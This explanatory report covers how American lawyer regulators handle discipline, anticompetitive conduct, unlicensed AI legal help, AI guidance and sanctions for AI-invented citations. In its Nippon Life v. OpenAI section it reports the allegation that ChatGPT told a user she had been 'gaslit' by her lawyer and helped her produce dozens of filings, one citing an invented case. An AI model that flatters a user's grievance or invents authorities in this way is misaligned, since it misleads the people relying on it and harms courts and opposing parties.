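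The State Bar began making changes before the audit appeared. In February 2022 it told staff when to keep investigating after a complainant withdraws, and that year it also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. The auditors wanted written criteria for private outcomes and an outside reviewer to choose and check closed cases. Until then the reviewer had not chosen the cases and had reported to the managers whose work was being reviewed. The State Bar accepted all but one of the findings and recommendations but said it would need much more money. Since 2023, California lawyers have had to register their client trust accounts every year and report certain serious misconduct by other lawyers, such as theft or fraud.

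These changes have not led to more discipline, and the State Bar has since expanded diversion, a nonpublic measure. It may now choose cases for private treatment more carefully, but clients still can't see the outcomes.

### Keeping competitors out

The clearest American ruling on boards that act against outsiders is the Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned any danger to customers. By law, six of the board's eight members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists.

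From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists and their suppliers to stop. In many of them it warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although state law did not mention teeth whitening. The letters drove the cheaper providers out of the market.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ruled that the board had unreasonably restrained trade. States are immune from that law when they choose to restrict competition, and the board argued that it shared this immunity as a state agency. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. A board controlled by active practitioners has immunity only if the state has clearly chosen to limit competition and actively supervises how the board does so. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market.

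Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that practitioners' ethical standards can blend with their private motives in ways that they find hard to notice, a danger he called a "structural risk". The majority did not accuse the dentists of bad faith, and under the ruling a challenger does not have to prove that anyone on the board meant to act selfishly. This is essentially the theory of capture without bribery.

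The decision is about competition, so it does not help a client whose complaint a board ignores. It also does not affect much of lawyer regulation, because antitrust law does not apply to rules that a state's highest court makes for lawyers. A bar acting on its own is more open to antitrust liability. The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), in which it had refused antitrust immunity to a state bar that joined in anticompetitive activity for its members' benefit.

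### Who gains from the ban on unlicensed AI advice?

Every state allows only licensed lawyers to practise law, except that people may represent themselves. Breaking this rule is called the unauthorised practice of law. A chatbot that drafts a lawsuit for someone seems to break it, and a pending case in Illinois may decide whether the chatbot's maker is responsible. The facts of that case come mainly from the insurer that brought it, and no court has ruled on them.

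*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the dispute. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life's American insurance company in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her the release she had signed ruled that out. She allegedly gave their correspondence to OpenAI's ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT answered that she had. She fired her lawyers and, according to Nippon, used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings, one of which cited an invented case.

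Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million, a figure reported in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice and can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon alleges. Nippon answers that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and formed the intent itself through the way it trained the model.

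OpenAI praises ChatGPT's legal help while describing it as a predictor of words. Kalish thinks this is inconsistent, but both claims can be true, since a legal textbook can be useful without intending anything. OpenAI raises intent to answer the claims of interference and abuse of process, however, and this does not settle whether a company practises law when its product writes a motion for a particular person. Kalish thinks a friend without a licence who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law.

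Illinois's licensing laws have mixed origins. In 1841 the state's Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, reasoning that the licensing rule protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, lawyers began losing transactional and clerical work to companies, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from practising law. That ban seems to fit OpenAI better, but Nippon sued the company under the older law on unlicensed individuals.

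The way these rules work today gives critics some support. In an August 2026 draft, a committee working on reform for the Utah Supreme Court reviewed the research and noted that prosecutions are rare and that lawyers report unlicensed practice more often than consumers do (Utah Supreme Court, *Workgroup Meeting*, 2026). Some scholars take this as a sign that the rules are meant to suppress competition. The evidence is not conclusive, because lawyers are more likely than clients to recognise bad legal advice. But it resembles the dentists' complaints closely enough to justify asking for evidence of harm before anyone enforces the ban.

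Though rarely enforced, the ban on unlicensed practice still discourages some of the people most likely to use AI carefully, and it does little for someone in Dela Torre's position. According to the Utah Supreme Court draft, some legal services providers with little money avoid AI tools because they fear a charge of unlicensed practice, while general chatbots write court papers for anyone who asks.

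Utah tried relaxing the rules in 2020 by letting approved companies offer services that would otherwise break them. Consumers made very few complaints about the companies that used software with some lawyer involvement. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the data were limited and no service with little or no lawyer involvement ever launched. The Utah committee now proposes to exempt legal software that carries particular disclaimers. A disclaimer costs little to add and warns users of mistakes, but it doesn't improve the advice.

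Colorado asks for more safeguards. IAALS's *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety* describes a September 2025 policy under which the state's lawyer regulator will generally not pursue certain technology providers. To qualify, providers must have lawyer supervision or another form of quality assurance, tell users that they are not lawyers, and be open about privacy. The policy does not cover cases about imprisonment, safety or custodial decisions. It is a three-year pilot without the force of law, so a provider that meets every condition could presumably still face a private lawsuit like Nippon's.

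Consumer protection law can be used to police bad AI advice whether or not the provider holds a licence. The FTC accused DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In January 2025 the agency approved an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and to stop making such comparisons without evidence. An order like this covers advertising, so it would not reach a company that made no promises about its product. Still, whether a product works matters more to a client than whether its maker belongs to the bar, and the FTC does not compete with DoNotPay.

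### What the bar's defenders reply

Courts, not bar officials, have the final say over serious discipline and can correct a lenient decision, as California's Supreme Court did with Drexel Bradshaw, the self-dealing trustee. But a court can rule only on the cases that reach it. The State Bar decided not to discipline Girardi even after a federal appeals court had sanctioned him. Judges also attended Girardi's parties, so they may be less detached from the profession than this defence assumes.

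Independence from the government is a stronger defence, since a lawyer might hesitate to represent an unpopular client if officials controlled licences. The Justice Department's 2026 plan to review bar complaints against its own lawyers suggests that this worry is realistic. That is a good reason to keep politicians out of individual cases, but it does not explain why lawyers should hold most of the seats, since members of the public can be independent of the government too.

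Defenders can also point out, correctly, that outside scrutiny exposed the failures in California and led to reforms, but earlier warnings had achieved little. Around 2011 Lazar, then an outside auditor, reviewed a closed case against Girardi and argued for reopening it. In 2014 a law firm investigating other problems at the State Bar found it "striking" how often Girardi's firm came up, and warned that he might appear to receive special treatment. Both warnings went to the State Bar, which brought no public charges against him until 2021. The 2022 audit was harder to ignore because the legislature had ordered it and the auditors addressed their findings to the governor and legislative leaders.

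## How quickly did lawyers' regulators respond to AI?

American bars began advising lawyers about AI within a year of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Florida had no enforceable statewide rules on AI-invented citations until about three and a half years after the release, and California's changes are still in draft. Regulators defend this pace by saying that lawyers' duties already covered AI. That argument is strong for invented cases but much weaker for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human involvement.

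### From advice to rules

| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT's release | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 30, 2023 | A federal judge in Texas orders lawyers to certify how they used AI | 6 | Yes, in his court |
| November 2023 | The State Bar of California publishes guidance | 12 | No |
| July 29, 2024 | The American Bar Association issues Formal Opinion 512 | 20 | No |
| Late May 2026 | Florida's Supreme Court requires filers to verify authorities | 42 | Yes, from June 15 |
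| June 1, 2026 | New York's AI policy for court filings takes effect | 42 | Its model rule binds only where a judge adopts it |
| June 26, 2026 | The Supreme Court of Texas proposes a verification rule | 43 | Only once adopted |
| January 12, 2027 | The latest comment period on California's proposals closes | 49 | No |

In November 2023, California's state bar probably became the first to issue guidance on generative AI. The guidance explained how lawyers' existing duties applied to the technology and created no new ones.

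The best-known national guidance is Formal Opinion 512, in which the American Bar Association's ethics committee interprets the model rules. *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, by Browning and Brescia, reprints the text. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable, up-to-date understanding of what each tool can and cannot do, though they do not have to become AI experts. They also need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a "self-learning" tool, which may reveal it to other users, and a standard clause in the engagement letter does not count as that consent.

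Under the opinion, lawyers must also tell clients about their use of AI if clients ask or if the output will influence a significant decision. They must check everything they submit to a court for false citations, misstatements and missing authorities. Firm managers must set AI policies and train their staff. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. The opinion is advisory, so a state must still prove a breach of its own rules to discipline a lawyer.

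Enforceable rules came mostly from courts. Florida's rule requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The ABA Journal reports that Florida judges now have express authority to sanction not only lawyers who break the rule but also self-represented litigants, whom bar discipline cannot reach because they have no law licence. In June 2026 Rhode Island's Supreme Court amended its rules to confirm that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated work.

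The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would go further than a reminder by making anyone who signs a filing represent that they had verified its accuracy, including that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The existing rule mainly covers groundless filings made in bad faith or to harass an opponent, and a careless lawyer who trusted a chatbot could deny both motives. The court expected the change to take effect on October 1, 2026, but *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) still described it as a proposal later that month.

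California has moved more slowly. In August 2025 its Supreme Court told the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the official comments on the conduct rules, and to consider AI agents as well. The State Bar's ethics committee approved a draft in March 2026, according to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). After public comments, the committee narrowed part of the draft. Under the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lawyer who exposes client information to an AI tool "reveals" it only if doing so creates a substantial risk that the information will be used in a way that conflicts with the duty of confidentiality.

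A second comment period closed in August, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page now lists another that runs until January 12, 2027. By then nearly 17 months will have passed since the court's letter, and the court will still have to approve the result. Consultation alone can't explain the delay, since Texas planned to go from proposal to enforceable rule in about 14 weeks.

California's changes would not create any new enforceable duty for lawyers, even if the court approves them. The committee is amending only the comments to the rules, and in California a comment cannot itself be a basis for discipline. David Majchrzak, president of the Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers, told the ABA Journal that the rules "will remain exactly the same".

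### Judges moved first

A judge can set requirements for cases in their own court within a day by issuing a standing order, which needs no public consultation. In late May 2023, news broke that lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Within days, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers appearing before him to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against traditional sources. Other judges then issued their own orders.

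Judges' orders on AI can be inconsistent, so a lawyer with cases before five judges may have to follow five sets of instructions. The orders also don't protect a client whose lawyer uses AI to draft a will or a contract. Bars are slower partly because their guidance has to cover every lawyer in a state and every kind of legal work.

New York has tried to offer a common rule while letting individual judges decide whether to adopt it. Williams (2026), who works for one of the state's appellate courts, describes this model rule in *From Process to Evidence*. Where a judge adopts it, anyone who files a document drafted with AI must review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fictitious material. Elsewhere in the state, lawyers and self-represented litigants still have the general duties that come with signing a filing.

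Some courts considered an AI rule and decided against it. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed making lawyers and self-represented litigants certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed its output for accuracy. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 and reminded filers that they were already responsible for what they filed.

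The court was later able to punish misuse without the certificate. In February 2026 it fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with fabricated material, after an order that, according to The Texas Lawbook, listed 16 problems for the lawyer to explain. A certificate might still have prompted the lawyer to check the brief.

### Were new rules necessary?

Many people who prosecute and defend lawyers in disciplinary cases think the existing rules are enough. Seana Willing, the chief disciplinary counsel in Texas, told the ABA Journal that "what we have in place is sufficient" until experience shows otherwise. Ryan Groff, who lectures on legal technology, argued that regulators should not have to rewrite the rules for every new tool. Rules about particular products also become outdated faster than broad duties.

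The argument that existing rules were enough is convincing for invented cases. Lawyers already had to know the law they cited and tell courts the truth, and they could look up any citation before filing it. The judge in *Mata* sanctioned the lawyers in June 2023 without any AI rule. An earlier rule might have helped with warnings and with self-represented litigants, but few lawyers could honestly have believed that citing a fictitious case was allowed.

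It is much less clear how much checking a lawyer must do when the output is too long to check in full. Formal Opinion 512 ties the amount of review to the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts does not have to read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a subset and found the summaries accurate. The committee did not suggest how big the subset should be or what error rate would be acceptable.

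Those omissions matter because a lawyer could arguably satisfy the opinion by testing the tool on either 20 contracts or 300. A tool that gets one summary in ten wrong would make no mistakes on 20 randomly chosen contracts about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), yet it would make about 100 mistakes in 1,000 contracts. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent, the lawyer would need about 300 summaries in a row with no mistakes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

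Sampling is also less useful for a single legal brief. Williams distinguishes errors that appear in a document, such as an invented quotation, from omissions, such as a controlling case that the AI missed. A reader can look up the quotation but can find the missing case only by redoing the research, because nothing in the document indicates that it is missing. Williams also cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification.

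AI agents make this problem worse because much of their work never appears in the final document. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) presented California's updated guidance to the State Bar's trustees in May, in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*. The guidance gives preparing responses in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, as one use of an agent. An agent might search 10,000 emails, discard most of them and draft answers from the rest. A lawyer who reads only the draft will not notice if the agent discarded a crucial email, but rereading all 10,000 would remove most of the benefit of using the agent.

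Under the guidance, lawyers should not let agents give legal advice or prepare and file court papers without "meaningful attorney supervision", and should increase their oversight as the system becomes more autonomous. This is sensible, but it does not specify whether the lawyer in the example should read 50 discarded emails or 5,000. The proposed comments offer even less guidance. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, an article linked to the legal technology company Steno, points out that the draft does not use the term "agentic AI", although the Supreme Court had specifically raised the subject.

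Some vagueness is reasonable. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, told the ABA Journal that rules should set out the process lawyers need to follow and leave decisions about risk to them and their clients. Courts judge lawyers by what is reasonable in many other areas too. But lawyers can't judge risk sensibly without some idea of how often a tool fails at a given task, and Williams finds that New York's rules and guidance repeatedly call for such evidence when it does not exist. The state's court system is firmer with its own judges and staff, telling them that general-purpose AI tools are not suitable for legal research or writing.

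Researchers can produce some of the missing evidence. Demir gave AI models passages from court opinions that cited a case and asked them to pick the holding the case was cited for. When none of the listed holdings was right, six generative models (run on low reasoning settings where they had them) still chose one between 38 and 86 percent of the time. Demir halved the wrong citations by accepting an answer only when a second, cheaper type of model agreed. Regulators could use results like these to recommend particular checks, though a test on short passages differs greatly from an agent's work on a whole case.

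Most of the new rules restate lawyers' clearest existing duty, to check that cited authorities are real. They give little guidance on the harder question of how to supervise work that a lawyer can't fully review. Until regulators answer it, malpractice suits and disciplinary cases will probably set the standard, after clients have been harmed.

### Complaints written by AI

Regulators may also struggle with the complaints they receive. Ashley Krenelka Chase, a law professor at Stetson University, expects AI to increase the number of complaints and make them look more serious. In the past, a convicted defendant angry with a public defender might have sent a short handwritten letter. Chase writes in *Synthetic Grievances* that a chatbot can now turn the same anger into several pages of formal allegations, citing ethics rules and perhaps invented cases. Such a complaint takes minutes to write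 but can take hours or days to investigate. Regulators also usually cannot penalise non-lawyers for baseless complaints.

Chase thinks criminal defence lawyers would suffer most. She cites a study of Wisconsin complaints from 2013 to 2016, in which more than 30 percent concerned criminal matters and clients in custody were nearly five times as likely to complain as others. She worries that lawyers will start working to protect themselves. In her example, a public defender considers a motion to exclude evidence. The motion would take eight to ten hours and has a 10 percent chance of success, but would probably end the case if it worked. Fearing a later complaint, the lawyer might spend another five hours documenting the decision, or drop the motion.

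There is little evidence that such a surge in complaints has begun. Chase reports that defence lawyers describe more complaints that are unusually polished and full of citations, but she acknowledges that there are no systematic data. Her footnote for these accounts cites only a telephone interview with Chase, so readers cannot tell how many lawyers she heard from. Her national total of complaints is from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

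Indirect evidence suggests that she could be right. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, in which the share of text that software flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1 percent in 2023 to about 18 percent in 2026. People who use AI to draft lawsuits will presumably use it to complain about lawyers too. Complaints to the State Bar of California have also been rising, but nobody has shown that AI is the reason.

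More complaints would not necessarily be bad, because bars rely heavily on clients to report misconduct. A chatbot could help someone with little education explain that a lawyer has kept their settlement money. Chase accepts that AI can help people make legitimate complaints, but she wants everyone who complains to certify, under penalty of perjury, whether they used AI and that a person has verified the contents. She also wants regulators to dismiss, within 30 days, any complaint that cites invented authorities.

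Quickly dismissing a complaint because it cites an invented case seems a mistake. A client does not need to cite any cases to report a theft, so the invented case is very weak evidence about whether the theft happened. Threatening perjury charges could also frighten off honest people. It would be safer for staff to ignore the legal argument and check the alleged facts, starting with any bank records or letters the client can provide.

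### When the regulator uses AI

According to Chase, the State Bar of California suggested in its 2024 discipline report that it might work with technology companies to automate the first screening of complaints. Automation would appeal to a regulator with rising complaints and too few staff. Software could group complaints about the same lawyer, which might have helped staff notice the pattern in Thomas Girardi's cases sooner. But software trained on the State Bar's past decisions would learn to close the kinds of cases that the state's auditor found staff had wrongly closed. Using software to find cases that deserve a second look would be less risky than letting it dismiss complaints.

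In April 2025 the State Bar of California disclosed that its testing contractor, ACS Ventures, had used AI to help develop 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions on the February bar exam. ACS was also responsible for assessing whether the exam's questions were reliable. The State Bar said that expert panels had reviewed the questions before the exam. The California Supreme Court, which oversees the exam, had encouraged the State Bar in 2024 to look into AI as a way to improve testing, but it did not learn until after the exam that AI had been used to write questions.

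AI was not the main cause of that exam's failure. Many applicants lost time to software crashes and other technical faults, and no public evidence shows that the 23 questions changed who passed. The State Bar of California's *2025 Annual Report* lists remedies including refunds, fee waivers, scoring adjustments and a reorganisation that separated the staff who develop the exam from those who administer it. Nobody had told the court about the use of AI, and that separation alone would not have prevented this lapse.

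## What happens to lawyers who file AI-invented cases?

Most American lawyers caught filing AI-invented cases seem to face consequences only from the judge in their case. Some pay a fine, others get a warning, and perhaps a fifth have their conduct reported to a disciplinary authority. Several lawyers were suspended in 2026, mostly those who had also misled a court. There is little sign that any of this has deterred other lawyers, although the data are too poor to rule it out.

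### Counting the cases

The main evidence is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list of court decisions that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, has maintained since 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on November 23, 2026. Charlotin normally adds a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had made up, though he includes a few in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. The list leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not write about.

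Many entries on the list are not sanctions, and most of the people in them are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on October 12, 2026, and counted the American decisions among its 2,184 entries.

| US entries, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Self-represented litigants | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, with a sum of money to pay | 158 |
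| Lawyers, flagged "professional sanction" | 116 |

The lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In July, Langham went through the same list for Maryland's state bar association and found a similar number of lawyer cases for 2025, 208 (*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, 2026).

Most of the 116 professional sanctions seem to be referrals, which only ask the bar to look into a lawyer's conduct, rather than punishments by the bar. Langham describes what appear to be the same entries as "disciplinary referrals", with 59 in 2025 and 21 in 2026 up to late July. Ham (2026), in *When AI gets lawyers in trouble*, counted 70 cases worldwide by mid-January that had gone to regulators such as the State Bar of California. The flag probably covers some suspensions too, but the list does not show how the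 referrals ended.

Only 27 percent of the lawyer entries include a sum to pay, and the median sum is $3,000. These sums include penalties and awards of the other side's legal fees, which can be much larger. The highest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. A court in Alabama ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

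A fine can also start a disciplinary case. Ham notes that California lawyers must themselves report sanctions of more than $1,000 to the State Bar, even if the judge does not. The State Bar would therefore learn of a fine at the national median without a complaint from a client.

### From the filing to the penalty

Judges have usually acted within months, while suspensions by lawyers' regulators have taken up to a year and a half.

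| Case | Who noticed the fakes | Court penalty | Suspension | Time from filing to last penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | Opposing lawyers | $5,000 | None from the court | Under 4 months |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | The lawyer himself | None listed | 90 days served | Under 12 months |
| Mary (Jisuh) Lee, Ontario | The judge | Contempt case pending | 6 months | About 14 months |
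| Arleesha Wilson, Ohio | Opposing side | $7,500 | Indefinite | About 18 months |

The lawyers in *Mata* filed their brief on March 1, 2023, in a passenger's injury claim against an airline. They had turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find several of the decisions the brief cited. The passenger's lawyers at first stood by the citations and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On June 22 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

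*Crabill* was the first of these cases to end in a lawyer's suspension. According to Vaquill, Crabill discovered the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court, and then falsely blamed a legal intern. In November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's public release, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day. He had to serve only 90 days of that if he completed two years of probation.

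Wilson's case took longer and involved more than fake citations. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the city of Cleveland asked a federal court in April 2025 to dismiss her client's lawsuit, and Wilson filed a brief in reply. About two weeks later, the city pointed out that four of the cases she cited did not exist. The court told her to produce them, and she sent 1,395 pages of other decisions. She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a contempt hearing.

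The federal court fined her $7,500 in October 2025. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely on November 24, 2026, but by then the case against her covered five client matters. One couple had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roofing dispute. It is hard to say what penalty the four invented cases alone would have brought.

The lawyer Thomas Neusom's two-year suspension in Florida also followed misconduct beyond filing AI-invented cases. Artigliere (2026), in *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context*, reviewed the findings against Neusom, who had repeatedly ignored court rules, filed for bankruptcy in bad faith to stop an eviction, and failed to attend his own disciplinary hearing. Artigliere, a retired judge, worries that lawyers will remember the case as a two-year suspension for a chatbot's mistake.

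California's cases are more clearly about citations. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that in April 2026 the State Bar announced one suspension and charges against two other lawyers. Sepideh Ardestani, who had no disciplinary record in 14 years of practice, accepted a one-year suspension with all but 30 days stayed. A federal court had already fined her $1,500 for a single motion that cited decisions that did not exist or did not support her argument. According to California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026), all three lawyers relied on generative AI, but Ardestani denied it and blamed human error. The State Bar did not need to determine whether she had used AI, because lawyers must check their citations wherever they come from.

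The State Bar charged the other two, Steven Romeyn and Omid Khalifeh, within two days of each other. Khalifeh's charges concern a trademark suit in 2025, so prosecutors took 15 months at most to file them. That is fast for the State Bar, whose cases averaged 757 days to reach this stage in fiscal year 2025. Fake citations are unusually easy to prove because the evidence is already in a public court file and a judge has often made findings about it.

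The fastest follow-up came from a federal agency instead of a bar. On June 3, 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. One of them, Mike Singh Sethi, also represented clients in immigration proceedings. Mullane (2026) explains in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* that the Board of Immigration Appeals must immediately suspend any lawyer whom a federal court has suspended, once government counsel file proof. The board suspended Sethi on July 1, four weeks after the Ninth Circuit's decision.

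Sethi argued that his clients would suffer and that a duty to disclose or verify his use of AI would protect the public enough. The board rejected both arguments on September 15 and matched the Ninth Circuit's six months, starting from the same day in June. It could move this quickly because it accepted the court's findings instead of investigating again.

Opponents and judges found most of these fakes. No client or bar investigator did so in any case where the finder is clear. Bars therefore depend on courts to detect fakes, much as they depend on clients to report neglect. This works in litigation because the other side's lawyers have every reason to look up each citation. Courts can also check citations themselves, but this adds to their work. In Ardestani's case, the court had to check every citation in the motion.

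### The price of lying

Courts have often treated lying about fake cases as more serious than filing them. The judge in *Mata* based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' evasions and false statements after the problem came up. The Fifth Circuit, which imposed a $2,500 fine in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026, wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had the lawyer been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark about the lawyers in *Lnu*, who had asked to correct their brief without mentioning AI.

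Ontario's tribunal distinguished most clearly between relying on invented cases and lying about them. Mach (2026) reports in *‘Out of character’* that Lee, a Toronto lawyer, filed an argument containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and that in the spring of 2025 the judge could not find them. She told him that her staff had used ChatGPT without her knowledge, and repeated this to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers. In fact, she had written the document herself and had not employed an associate since 2020. The tribunal was "concerned" by her reliance on the invented cases but "extremely troubled" by the lies. In July 2026, it suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay the Law Society $10,000.

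Lee's penalty was harsher than most of the American ones for comparable conduct. Ardestani served a suspension of 30 days and Crabill served 90. The Ninth Circuit's six-month suspension initially applied only to practice before that court, whereas Lee's six months covered all legal work. The mitigating factors in her case included 30 years without discipline and the fact that she was representing her client for free. But one case can't show that Ontario is generally stricter, and Lee had lied to her regulator as well as to the court and agreed to the six months.

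Lawyers who are candid about their errors can avoid a penalty altogether. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, according to Law360 Pulse's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them and spared the third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

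Rewarding honesty makes sense because courts need lawyers to admit mistakes before a judge relies on them. Artigliere defends this approach and wants courts to weigh the lawyer's state of mind, the checks made before filing, the response once someone spotted the error, and the harm done. He thinks a fine and a reprimand would be devastating enough for almost any lawyer.

The drawback is that a lawyer who skips the checks, gets caught and apologises at once can expect only a small fine or a warning. The heavy penalties deter lawyers from covering up, which is worthwhile, but they do much less to make lawyers look up the cases they cite before filing.

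### Do large firms get off more lightly?

Most of the firms caught filing AI-invented cases are small. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40 percent had between two and 25 lawyers. Only two, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers.

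Small firms handle a great deal of ordinary litigation, so these shares alone do not prove that they are more careless. A fair comparison would need their share of all court filings. Resources probably make a difference, though. A large firm can pay for full research databases and have a junior lawyer check every citation, while a solo practitioner may be finishing the brief alone on the night it is due. Lee told the Law Society that she had been short of time and filed at the last minute.

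Bigger firms that get caught do not receive noticeably lower fines. In December 2025 a federal court in California fined Hagens Berman, a well-known plaintiffs' firm, and one of its lawyers $10,000, more than three times the median. Ham reports that the lawyer had used ChatGPT to draft substantial parts of several briefs and that nobody checked the results. The court refused to let the firm withdraw the briefs, and ordered it to report the sanction to the State Bar and to file a certification with each later brief in the case.

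A firm's size may have more effect on who bears the blame. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware decision of November 13, 2026. A lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

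That outcome gives firms a reason to train their staff, but it also lets them rely on simply having a policy to protect them. Training had not stopped even the lawyer who led the firm's work on AI. Solo practitioners have no such protection, since they are both the firm and the person who signed the brief. A suspension also harms them more, because they have no colleagues to keep the practice going.

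### Have the penalties deterred anyone?

Cases involving American lawyers rose about 15-fold between 2024 and 2025, after the publicity around *Mata* and the first suspensions. This doesn't necessarily mean that deterrence failed, because lawyers' growing use of AI may explain some of the rise. Surveys cited by Williams found that the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14 to 26 percent over roughly the same period, and that about 40 percent of organisations had adopted it by 2026.

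Dividing the increase in cases by the increase in users suggests that cases per user rose about eightfold (15 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 8). That figure is almost certainly too high, because some of the growth must come from better detection and record-keeping. Charlotin only started his list in April 2025, so he had to find the 2024 cases afterwards, and judges and opposing lawyers have since learned what to look for.

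Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants is a better test of whether the threat of discipline makes lawyers more careful. Judges can fine self-represented litigants or dismiss their cases, but no bar can suspend them. If the threat works, lawyers should account for a shrinking share of the filings that cite invented cases. Langham's figures allow a rough version of this test.

| US cases | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
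|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Self-represented litigants | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers as a share of all US cases | 40% | 38% |

The lawyers' share barely moved, although growth in the number of people suing without a lawyer should have pushed it down even if discipline had no effect. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million federal civil filings, found that the share of cases brought by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11 percent before generative AI became widespread to 17 percent afterwards. So the comparison gives no sign that professional discipline adds much to the penalties courts already impose. The test is crude because lawyers may have adopted AI at a different pace than people without lawyers, and judges may be more likely to write about fake cases when a lawyer filed them.

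More encouragingly, Charlotin's worldwide count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 when Robert wrote in late November. Charlotin told Robert that he attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, technology companies have done more than bars or courts to reduce fake citations.

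Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. His list had only 806 entries in mid-January, but subtracting the four quarterly figures from his total leaves about 944 cases from before 2026. He must have added well over 100 older decisions since January, and he will probably find more from recent months too. The count for American lawyers rose by 105 between July 27 and October 10, or 1.4 a day, compared with 1.2 a day over the first seven months of the year. Some of those 105 may also be older cases, but the count shows no sign of a decline.

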